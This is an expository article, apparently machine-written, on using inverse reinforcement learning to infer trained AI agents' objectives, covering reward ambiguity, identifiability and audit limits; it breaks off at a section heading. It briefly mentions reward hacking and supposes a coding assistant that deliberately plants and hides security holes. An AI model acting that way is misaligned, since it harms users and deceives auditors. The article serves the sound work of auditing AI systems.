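# Inferring the objectives of trained AI agents from their behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

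## What it means to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward that would explain how an agent acts. A reward is a number that scores what happens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Researchers developed IRL mainly to learn from human demonstrators such as pilots and drivers. Some now apply it to AI systems to find out what those systems are trying to achieve after training.

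The reason for inferring a system's objective is mostly practical. Tests cover only the situations a developer has tried, whereas a correct statement of the objective would let an auditor predict something about the system's behaviour in others. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) also raises a concern about training. The reward signals that shape language models are opaque, so developers may think a model has learned what they meant when it is exploiting a flaw in the signal (reward hacking). The paper proposes IRL as a diagnostic tool for auditors.

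### Decision processes, forwards and backwards

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

Take a corridor of five cells with a coin in cell 1 and a gem in cell 5. A robot starts in cell 2 and can step left or right, and the run ends when it picks up either object. The states are the cells and the actions are the two steps. Let the reward function give 1 for the coin, 2 for the gem and 0 for everything else. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each situation, for instance "always step right". The return of a run is its total reward, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

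return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, stepping left earns 1 at once, while walking right earns nothing for two steps and then 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 on the third, so the best policy is to go for the gem. With γ = 0.5, the gem is worth only 0.5 from cell 2, so the robot should take the coin. We will also use Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on.

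An observer who knows the layout and that γ is 0.9, but not the reward, watches the robot walk right and pick up the gem, then tries to determine which reward function explains the walk. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the general problem as determining the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given the decision process without its reward.

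Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. If the gem is worth g and the coin is worth c, walking right is optimal for the robot whenever 0.81g is at least c. This is true if the gem is worth 2 and the coin 1, or if the gem is worth 10 and the coin −3. It is also true if both are worth 0, because every policy is then equally good. The set of reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well is called the reward ambiguity, and every IRL method needs some way of choosing from it. Every method also needs a planner, which maps a reward function to a policy, because a reward function alone doesn't predict behaviour.

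### Where the problem came from

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace a version of this question in control engineering to Rudolf Kalman, who posed the "inverse optimal control" problem in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning. Arora and Doshi report that he hoped it would help model human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to write down by hand. He also argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy. If the gem moves to cell 1, a copied policy of walking right becomes useless, but a planner using the reward "the gem is worth 2" still reaches the gem.

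Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave the first algorithms for choosing among them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) then applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where a person can demonstrate good performance but would struggle to say how much each consideration counts. In the application that drew the most attention, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a controller for a remote-controlled helicopter. Others used IRL to predict the routes of taxi drivers and the movements of pedestrians.

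### Three families of method

Most of the foundational methods are maximum-margin, maximum-entropy or Bayesian, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which takes the grouping from earlier surveys. Many of them share a simplification. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of a situation that the researcher chooses in advance:

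R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … = w·φ(s, a)

In the corridor there are two features, "picks up the gem" and "picks up the coin", with weights w = (g, c). The value of a policy π, its average return, is V(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. Walking right from cell 2 gives μ = (0.81, 0), and stepping left gives μ = (0, 1). The learner only has to find w, but it cannot recover a motive that none of the features captures.

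Maximum-margin methods assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, or close to it. They look for weights under which the demonstrator's policy π_E beats every alternative by a clear distance:

w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π) + 1 for every other policy π

The 1 is arbitrary because the weights can be rescaled. The method returns a single reward function. Ng and Russell's version chooses it by maximising the gap between the best action and the next best, summed over all states, with a penalty on large rewards. In the corridor, the gaps in cells 2, 3 and 4 add up to 1.171g − c. If each object's reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the sum is largest when g = 1 and c = −1, which would mean that the robot is averse to coins. This aversion comes from the rule for breaking ties and has no support in the robot's walk. A penalty on large rewards can bring the coin's reward back to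 0, but a penalty that is too heavy also reduces the gem's reward to 0.

Abbeel and Ng start from recordings of an expert's behaviour instead of a full policy. Their algorithm guesses some reward weights, finds the best policy for them, compares the features that policy collects with those the expert collected, and revises the weights until the two are close. They guarantee that the resulting policy will perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, but they say the algorithm may never recover that function. This guarantee is enough for someone building a helicopter controller, but not for someone who wants to know what the pilot cares about.

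Maximum-entropy methods drop the assumption of perfect choice. Arora and Doshi present them as a response to the bias that a margin brings in. The version by Brian Ziebart and colleagues considers every probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the demonstrator's average feature counts, and picks the most spread-out one (the one with the highest entropy), on the principle that it adds the fewest further commitments. Where the environment contains no chance, the result has a simple form, with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

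P(τ) = exp(w·μ(τ)) / Z

So the probability that the agent takes a trajectory rises exponentially with the trajectory's return, and the agent still sometimes takes worse ones. The learner chooses w to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible, which gives one set of weights and a prediction of how often each trajectory will occur. Suppose the robot goes for the gem in nine runs out of ten, and consider only the two direct routes. Then 0.81g − c must equal ln 9, about 2.2. The data determine only this difference, so g and c can rise together without changing the fit. If the robot never takes the coin, the best-fitting weights grow without bound, which is one reason practitioners penalise large weights.

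Bayesian methods return a whole probability distribution over reward functions. They start from a prior, P(R), and update it on the data D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The likelihood P(D | R) again needs a model of how the agent chooses. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, who introduced the approach, used one that has become standard:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; R))

An agent that follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes close to always taking the best action. Suppose the observer initially considers two reward functions equally likely, one with the gem worth 2 and the coin worth 1, the other with the gem worth 0 and the coin worth 1. The robot then takes a single step right from cell 2. With β = 1, the observer's belief in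 the first reward function rises from 50% to 59%; with β = 5, it rises to 77%. The results differ only because the observer assumed a different level of competence in each case.

### Training reward, behavioural objective and internal cause

For a system that learned its behaviour, "what it is trying to achieve" can refer to at least three things. Two of them are the training reward, which is the signal the developers used to train it, and the behavioural objective, which is the reward function that its behaviour appears to optimise. Suppose the corridor robot learned by reinforcement learning, its developers rewarded it for each gem, and the gem always lay at the right-hand end. The training reward is the reward for gems. After training, the robot walks right from every cell. "Get the gem" and "reach the right-hand end" explain this equally well, so each is a candidate for the behavioural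 objective.

Several mechanisms inside the robot could produce this behaviour. Its network might represent the gem and steer towards it, or it might equally have learned to output "right" whatever the input. A table listing one action for each cell would produce the same walk, and few people would say that the table was trying to reach gems.

IRL works from behaviour, so of these objectives it can recover at most the behavioural one, and only up to the reward ambiguity and under an assumed planner. A resemblance between the inferred reward and the training reward is informative about how training went, but checking for it requires a record of the training reward. A claim about the internal cause needs evidence from inside the system. Papers on language models often blur these distinctions. Joselowitz and colleagues describe their target as the hidden reward function that an agent "is implicitly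 optimizing", and Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, write of reward signals that models "internalize". Both groups fit a function that scores one model's outputs higher than another's. That function may track something that operates inside the model, but the fit by itself is no evidence that it does.

There may also be no objective to find. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, borrows a test for this from microeconomics. If a shopper with a fixed budget buys basket A in a week when she could have afforded basket B, and buys B in a week when A was cheaper, no utility function that rises with every good can account for both purchases. Afriat's theorem gives the exact conditions under which some such function fits a whole series of purchases. If they fail, the analyst stops. If they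 hold, Krishnamurthy estimates a set of utility functions. He regards a single best estimate as useless because any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits will also fit. Classical IRL assumes without testing that the demonstrator is optimal, and no behaviour could contradict this assumption because all behaviour is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

### When the demonstrator is a trained AI

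The early methods were designed for scarce demonstrations. Arora and Doshi list incomplete coverage as one of the main difficulties of IRL: recordings usually cover only part of the state space, so the learner must guess about the rest. This difficulty is smaller with an AI system, because the observer can put the system in any situation that can be constructed, run it a thousand times and count what it does. The extra data does not remove reward ambiguity, however, since a million walks down the corridor would still show only that 0.81g is at least c.

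An AI agent's training signal may also be on record, unlike a pilot's upbringing. Joselowitz and colleagues trained small language models to produce less toxic text using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model standing in for human judgement scores the outputs. Their reward was a toxicity classifier's score with its sign reversed. They then ran IRL on the models' outputs and compared the inferred reward with the one they had used. Researchers can also inspect the system's weights or return to the copy saved before training. Joselowitz and colleagues took their features from the internal representations of that earlier copy, the base model, and used its outputs as the inferior examples to compare with the trained model's.

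A gradeable target is a reference answer, or a score that tracks the truth, against which an examiner can mark a claim. The answer key to an arithmetic test is one example. A recorded training reward is a gradeable target for claims about what the developers rewarded, but a poor substitute for one when the claim is about what the model now pursues, because the model can pursue something other than what they rewarded. Claims about a model's goals seldom have a gradeable target, whereas claims about its capabilities often do.

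### Language models as decision processes

To apply IRL to a language model, researchers have to define the states and actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines them token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability to every token that might come next. For example, if the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the new state is "The color of the sky is", and the model might then choose "blue". The process stops when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit.

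Text generation is in some ways an easier setting than driving or flying a helicopter, because the transitions are deterministic and known exactly as long as only the model is writing. Once a user replies, or a program that the model has called returns a result, the state includes text that the model did not choose, and the observer has to model where that text came from. The discount factor determines whether the length of an answer matters. At γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300, and any lower value favours shorter answers. Sun and van der Schaar point out that text generation has no built-in equivalent of winning a game, so somebody has to construct the reward function from data.

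The alternative is to treat a whole answer as a single action. Patel and colleagues do this, calling the set-up a one-step contextual bandit: the prompt is the context, the completed answer o is the action, and a reward R(o) scores it. They argue that for single-turn tasks nothing is lost by ignoring the steps in between. Their reward is again a weighted sum, R(o) = θ·h(o), where h(o) is the list of numbers with which a pretrained model represents the answer. The data are pairs of answers, and Δ is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other. In this setting two of the families shrink to one-line losses, which the learner makes as small as possible over all the pairs:

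maximum margin: max(0, M − Δ)

maximum entropy: log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

The first loss is zero once the preferred answer leads by the required margin M. The second keeps falling as the lead grows, and the temperature τ sets how sharply it falls. The approach of Joselowitz and colleagues falls between the two formulations, because they define states and actions token by token but fit their reward to finished outputs.

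Treating the answer as one action also removes planning, since the value of an action is now its reward. If the model is Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an answer o is proportional to exp(βR(o)), so R(o) equals the logarithm of that probability divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. An arbitrarily complex reward function can therefore reproduce any model's behaviour perfectly by restating the model's own probabilities on a different scale. We learn something new from an inferred reward only if it is much simpler than the policy and still predicts held-out behaviour, meaning answers not used to fit it.

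In Patel and colleagues' pairs, the "preferred" answer is the one from the model after RLHF, and the other is from the base model. Neither model chose between the two answers. The fitted reward therefore describes how training changed the outputs, which is narrower than everything the trained model might be pursuing.

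## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

The kind of data determines how much ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited observation. Whether that ambiguity matters depends on how the observer intends to use the reward.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal when there are finitely many states and actions. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list of numbers R, one per state. Let P_a be the table of next-state probabilities when the agent takes action a, and P_π the same table when it follows its policy π. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

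(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. So the condition means that, in every state, the policy's action leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. For the corridor robot that always steps right, the condition simplifies to g ≥ 0 and 0.81g ≥ c.

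Each line of the condition is a linear inequality, and the rewards that satisfy them all form a wedge with its point at zero. The all-zero reward always meets the condition because it reduces every inequality to 0 ≥ 0, and any constant reward meets it too. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why no algorithm could fix this. An agent with zero reward may act in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore mistake some agents with goals for indifferent ones.

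### Rewriting a reward without changing behaviour

Some changes to a reward never affect what an optimal agent does. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number (positive scaling) only changes the units. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step also has no effect if the process never ends, because the agent collects the constant whatever it does. If the agent can end the run, the constant matters, because a positive one rewards the agent for continuing.

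Redistribution over next states involves chance. Suppose the reward can depend on where the agent lands, R(s, a, s′), and pressing a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. If landing in either room earns 1, the button has an expected reward of 1. It has the same expected reward if red earns 10 and blue earns −8. An agent that maximises its expected return acts the same way in both cases. In general, redistribution replaces R₁ with any R₂ such that, for every state s and action a,

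E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where S′ is the next state, drawn from the transition rule. Transitions that cannot happen don't enter the average, so their rewards can be anything.

Potential shaping moves reward along a path. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with 0 for the end of a run, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a potential to each state and γ is the discount factor. Over a run that starts in s₀, the discounted added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so the return of every run from s₀ changes by the same amount and the ranking of those runs stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever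 the transition rule.

Here is a small example. From state A an agent can stop, which ends the run with reward 1, or go to B, which earns 0 at the time. From B its only move ends the run with reward 2. The discount factor is 0.9. Now shape the reward with a potential of 3 at B and 0 elsewhere:

| | Stop at A | Go from A | End from B | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
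| Shaped reward | 1 | 2.7 | −1 | 2.7 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.8 |

Going is worth 1.8 and stopping is worth 1 under both rewards, so the agent goes. No amount of watching the agent in this world could distinguish the two rewards. In the first row, all the benefit of going comes from finishing at B, but an auditor who read the second row literally would report that the agent enjoys going and dislikes finishing at B.

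Suppose the world changes so that "go" ends the run at once and the agent never reaches B. Under the original reward, going earns 0 and stopping earns 1, so the agent should stop. Under the shaped reward, going earns 2.7, so the agent should go. This 2.7 is the sum of 0 for going and 0.9 × 3 for arriving at B, and a table with one entry per state and action keeps the whole sum even when the agent no longer arrives at B. Storing the reward per transition would not solve the problem, because the transition "go, then the run ends" never happened in the old world and the data therefore do not constrain its reward.

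### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked, for each common source of data, which changes to the reward would leave even an infinite amount of that data unchanged. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the rule by which the agent, or a judge comparing runs, turns rewards into choices. In the table, a "fragment" is any part of a run, down to a single step.

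| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, including every action that ties for best | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal; this includes scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping by a potential that is equal in all starting states; rewards on transitions no run can reach |
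| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards on impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scaling and rewards on impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |

Optimal behaviour reveals very little about the reward. In the example, an observer who sees the agent go learns only that stopping is worth no more than going, so if going is worth 1.8, the reward for stopping could be 1.79 or −100. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more because it makes mistakes at a measurable rate. With β = 1, it goes from A about 69% of the time, so the gap between the values of the two options is ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8. If all the rewards doubled, it would go 83% of the time, so the observer could detect the change in scale. These inferences work only if the observer already knows β.

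When the data are comparisons between runs, a judge who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect judge. Suppose three runs are worth 0, 1 and x, where x is more than 1. A perfect judge gives the same ranking whether x is 1.5 or 5. But an agent choosing between a sure 1 and a coin toss between 0 and x should take the sure 1 if x is 1.5 (the toss is worth 0.75 on average) and toss the coin if x is 5 (the toss is worth 2.5). A noisy judge with β = 1 would prefer the run worth x to the run worth 1 about 62% of the time if x is 1.5 and 98% of the time if x is 5, so you can work out from the frequencies how much better the run worth x is. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the noise having the Boltzmann form and on having enough data to measure each frequency exactly.

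Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, put the ambiguity left by a noisy agent into a form that is easy to count. Their agent is close to a Boltzmann-rational one, but it also expects its own future choices to be noisy and gets a bonus for their variety, with a weight λ that plays the part of 1/β. The rewards that would produce a policy π in such an agent are exactly those of the form

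R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Whatever v the observer picks turns out to be the agent's value function, that is, how good it is to be in each state. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n numbers remain free, one per state. In the example, v(B) = 2 gives the original reward and v(B) = −1 gives the shaped one. When researchers treat a language model's whole answer as a single action, the same freedom shrinks to the unknown constant for each prompt.

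In the usual formula for maximum-entropy methods, the probability of an action depends only on its immediate reward, which amounts to choosing a constant v. Cao and colleagues read this as a tacit assumption that the demonstrator is myopic. The fitted reward then has to account for everything the agent does for the sake of later states, as the 2.7 for going does in the shaped row.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) brings the results on policies into one framework and analyses what happens when the assumed model of the agent is wrong. It covers rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Ng and Russell, and later Cao and colleagues, analyse narrower kinds of reward, for which redistribution does not arise.

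### Ambiguity tolerance

If two rewards lead to the same decision, the ambiguity between them does no harm to someone who only needs the decision. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that application.

If someone wants a controller that performs as well as the demonstrator in the same environment, any of the policies or noisy comparisons in the table is enough, since every reward that fits the data has the right optimal policies. Noiseless comparisons may not be enough, because of cases like the coin toss.

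The same data can be useless for predicting what the agent would do in a different environment. Suppose the odds for the button with the red and blue rooms change from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of red. Under the reward that gives 1 for each room, the button is still worth 1. Under the reward that gives 10 for red and −8 for blue, it is now worth 8.2, and under one that gives −9 for red and 11 for blue, it is worth −7. All three rewards fit the old behaviour, and others that also fit it can give the button any value.

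Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the transition rule changes, and we choose any number we like for each state and action where the old and new rules differ. Then some reward is indistinguishable from the true one under the old rule but has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards under the new rule. So a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to be right in another. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often learned rewards fail in practice. It also requires rewards that depend on the next state. An observer could rule out such rewards by assumption, but the example with A and B shows that shaping alone can still reverse the best choice.

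Skalse and Abate make the same distinction between imitating an agent and understanding its motives. An auditor who wants to know what an AI system would do in a new environment can therefore tolerate much less ambiguity about its reward than an engineer copying a pilot's behaviour.

### Watching one agent in several environments

Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity covers the all-zero reward and changes of unit or baseline. For example, the state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, so Amin and Singh treat them as two ways of writing down the same incentives. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards would produce different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer watched. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x,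 which doesn't show whether square y is worth nothing to it or worth something, but less than x. If the observer moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then y is worth something to it.

The example with A and B works in the same way. Let the agent have the original reward and choose noisily with β = 1. In the old world it goes 69% of the time. In the changed world, where "go" ends the run, it goes 27% of the time, whereas the shaped reward predicts 85%. In fact the observer can solve for the missing number. In the old world,

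R(go) + 0.9v(B) − R(stop) = 0.8

and in the changed world,

R(go) − R(stop) = −1

Subtracting gives v(B) = 2, so the reward for ending from B is 2, as in the original row. The rewards are now determined, except that the same amount can be added to both rewards at A, which doesn't affect the agent's choice.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough. If two agents are assumed to share a reward but face sufficiently different transition rules or have different discount factors, then either exactly one reward fits both, up to a constant, or no single reward can explain both policies under the assumed planner. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the method fails when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same reward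 table. The data then can't distinguish that table from the original.

For these results, Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ and the transition rules. They warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, so going earns the same wherever it leads. If the reward can also depend on the next state, shaping leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. A shaped reward would then predict the agent's choices correctly in all of these environments but could still include a misleading −1 for finishing at B.

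Amin and Singh work out how many experiments an observer needs if the observer can impose any transition rule on d states and watch an agent act optimally under each rule. The observer first finds the best state by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for each remaining state, the agent can either stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α until the agent is indifferent, the observer learns where that state lies between worst and best. One experiment can test all the states at the same time, so the total grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where ε is the error allowed. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, the observer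 needs about 27 experiments.

Real observers usually can't impose any rule they like, so Amin and Singh also tested one who could only add and remove walls. Their simulated agent lived on a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and the discount factor was 0.8. With a single maze, the best method they tried had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. They then tried an algorithm that picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. After 25 mazes its error was about 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The choice of environment matters a lot, although the agent planned perfectly in every maze, which is the most favourable case.

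An observer with only one environment could instead assume more about the reward. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, one noisy policy can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. This fails when the process alternates between separate groups of states, because shifting reward from one group to the other then changes no choice. The method also relies heavily on the state-only assumption. If the reward in fact depends on how the system reaches a state, the method will search only among rewards that cannot represent this.

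### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Sometimes more data isn't available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods then pick an arbitrary reward from the ones that fit and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option whose loss is smallest in the worst case, over all the rewards that fit:

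choose x to minimise the maximum, over every reward r that fits, of loss(r, x)

For planning in a new environment, x is a policy, and the loss is how far its return under r falls short of the best possible. Suppose the only candidate rewards are the two in the table above, and "go" now ends the run. Stopping loses 1.7 if the shaped reward is the true one, and going loses 1 if the original is, so the worst-case rule selects going over stopping. Going 63% of the time and stopping otherwise limits the expected loss to 0.63 whichever reward is true, but it doesn't help the planner identify the true reward.

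Lazzati and Metelli's proposal also measures the ambiguity, whereas the framework of Skalse and colleagues only determines whether a use can tolerate it. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, values the objects on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. The learner sees one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of runs. The rewards that fit all six put her preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the data don't settle which driver she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by 1.64.

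Planning fits within Lazzati and Metelli's framework, but so far their algorithm only compares two policies. Also, if the goal is to output a reward, the robust choice may not fit the data, which would make it a strange account of what an agent wants. This can happen because the robust choice is a kind of centre of the set of rewards that fit the data, and the centre can lie outside the set.

### Which remedies work for a trained AI

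Watching one agent in several environments seems ideal for studying a trained AI, because an observer using simulation has nearly as much control as Amin and Singh's experimenter, who can impose any rule.

However, the theorems require the agent to act well for the same reward in each new environment, so its behaviour must reflect how that environment works. A trained network with fixed weights may not adapt in this way. Suppose the agent in the example receives the same observation at A after the change, and still goes 69% of the time. An observer who assumes that it has adapted will put 0.8 on the right-hand side of both equations and wrongly conclude that v(B) = 0, meaning that the agent values going for its own sake and places no value on B. The error comes entirely from assuming that the agent had adapted.

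The observer has to make the change in the environment visible to the system, for instance by describing it in a language model's prompt, and check that the system can respond to it. More training in the new environment might teach the system to respond, but it might also change what the system pursues. The observer can't vary the discount factor of a finished system. That would require training a second system, which might not pursue the same thing.

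Any system that can answer questions can provide comparisons. An observer can ask a language model many times which of two outcomes it prefers and treat the frequencies of its answers as noisy comparisons. If the answers follow the Boltzmann rule, these comparisons could leave very little ambiguity about the reward behind the answers, but the observer would still need evidence that the same reward drives the model's actions.

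Worst-case planning needs no new data, and an auditor can use the same calculation to decide whether to collect more. If some of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour would lead the system to take a harmful action in a new environment and others would not, the auditor doesn't yet know what the system will do there, so that environment is a good one to test next.

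## Why reward and rationality cannot both be read from behaviour

The identifiability results so far assume that the observer knows the planner, but often the observer doesn't. Suppose a coding assistant leaves a security hole in one program out of ten. It might be trying to write secure code and sometimes failing, or trying to leave a hole in a tenth of its programs and succeeding. A more capable version should leave fewer holes in the first case, but might hide them better in the second. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to infer both the assistant's goal and its competence from a single record of behaviour.

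In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) proved that no amount of behaviour alone can determine both an agent's reward and its rationality. They wrote about people, whose judgement fails in systematic ways.

### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent using a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Such a pair splits the policy into what the agent wants and how it pursues it.

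Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy:

for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The proof uses the planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. The theorem's converse half is that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some R gives p(R) = π. Behaviour therefore rules out the planners that could never have produced it, but no reward functions.

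The smallest case is an agent with two buttons that always presses the left one. Here are three compatible pairs:

| Description | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximiser that likes left | 1 | 0 | Press the button with the highest reward |
| A minimiser that dislikes left | −1 | 0 | Press the button with the lowest reward |
| A machine that wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Press left, whatever the rewards |

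Planners that respond to the reward cause the same problem as the planner in the last row, which ignores it. An agent that prefers the right button but always mistakes each button for the other will also press left, and it would press right if it preferred the left button.

### More environments do not help

An observer who knows the planner can remove much of the ambiguity about the reward by watching the agent in several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who doesn't know the planner but has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. Watching the agent in more environments wouldn't help this observer, because we can treat them all as regions of one large environment that the policy already covers. Every reward function therefore remains possible.

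The agent from the previous section could stop at A and earn 1, or go on to B and earn 2. An observer who knew that β was 1 could work out that B was worth 2 from how often the agent went on to B in the old world and in the changed one. Suppose instead that every reward is reversed, so that stopping earns −1 and ending from B earns −2, and that β = −1, so that the agent favours worse actions over better ones. This agent goes on to B exactly as often as the original in both worlds, so an observer who assumed β = −1 would conclude from the same data that B is worth −2. Observing a third world wouldn't show which observer was right, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour the same in every world.

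Bayesian inference doesn't help either. To work out how probable a policy is under a reward function, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p

The observations do not supply P(p). An observer who starts out thinking the left-presser is as likely to be the maximiser as the minimiser will still think so after a million presses. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

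Physics also has theories that no data can distinguish. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes the same predictions. Their relative probability will never change, but this is harmless in practice because either theory can be used to make predictions. The choice between theories of an agent's preferences can matter a great deal. Someone who wants to help the left-presser should protect the left button if the agent is the maximiser and remove it if the agent is the minimiser.

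### How much a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures how much this helper could lose. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the return of the best policy minus the return of π:

regret(π, R) = V_R(best) − V_R(π)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. If the helper must choose a policy without knowing anything about R, then for any policy it chooses, some reward function gives that policy at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

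This happens because no policy can do well under both a reward function and its negative. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function under which some policy π′ has this regret. Under R, the helper's policy π has regret V_R(best) − V_R(π). Under −R, returns change sign, so the helper could have earned −V_R(π′) by following π′, and its regret is at least V_R(π) − V_R(π′). The two regrets add up to at least V_R(best) − V_R(π′), which is M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

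With the two buttons, M is 2. A helper who always presses left loses 2 if left is worth −1 and right is worth 1. A helper who tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, which is half of M.

In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews, one referee wrote that Everitt's theorem already covered this case and that the paper's real contribution was its result on simplicity. Another remarked that regret is about performance, while the paper seemed to be about explaining what an agent wants. The second remark also applies to auditors, who aren't trying to serve an AI's reward function, so the regret bound matters less to them than the ambiguity that produces it.

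### Why a preference for simple explanations fails

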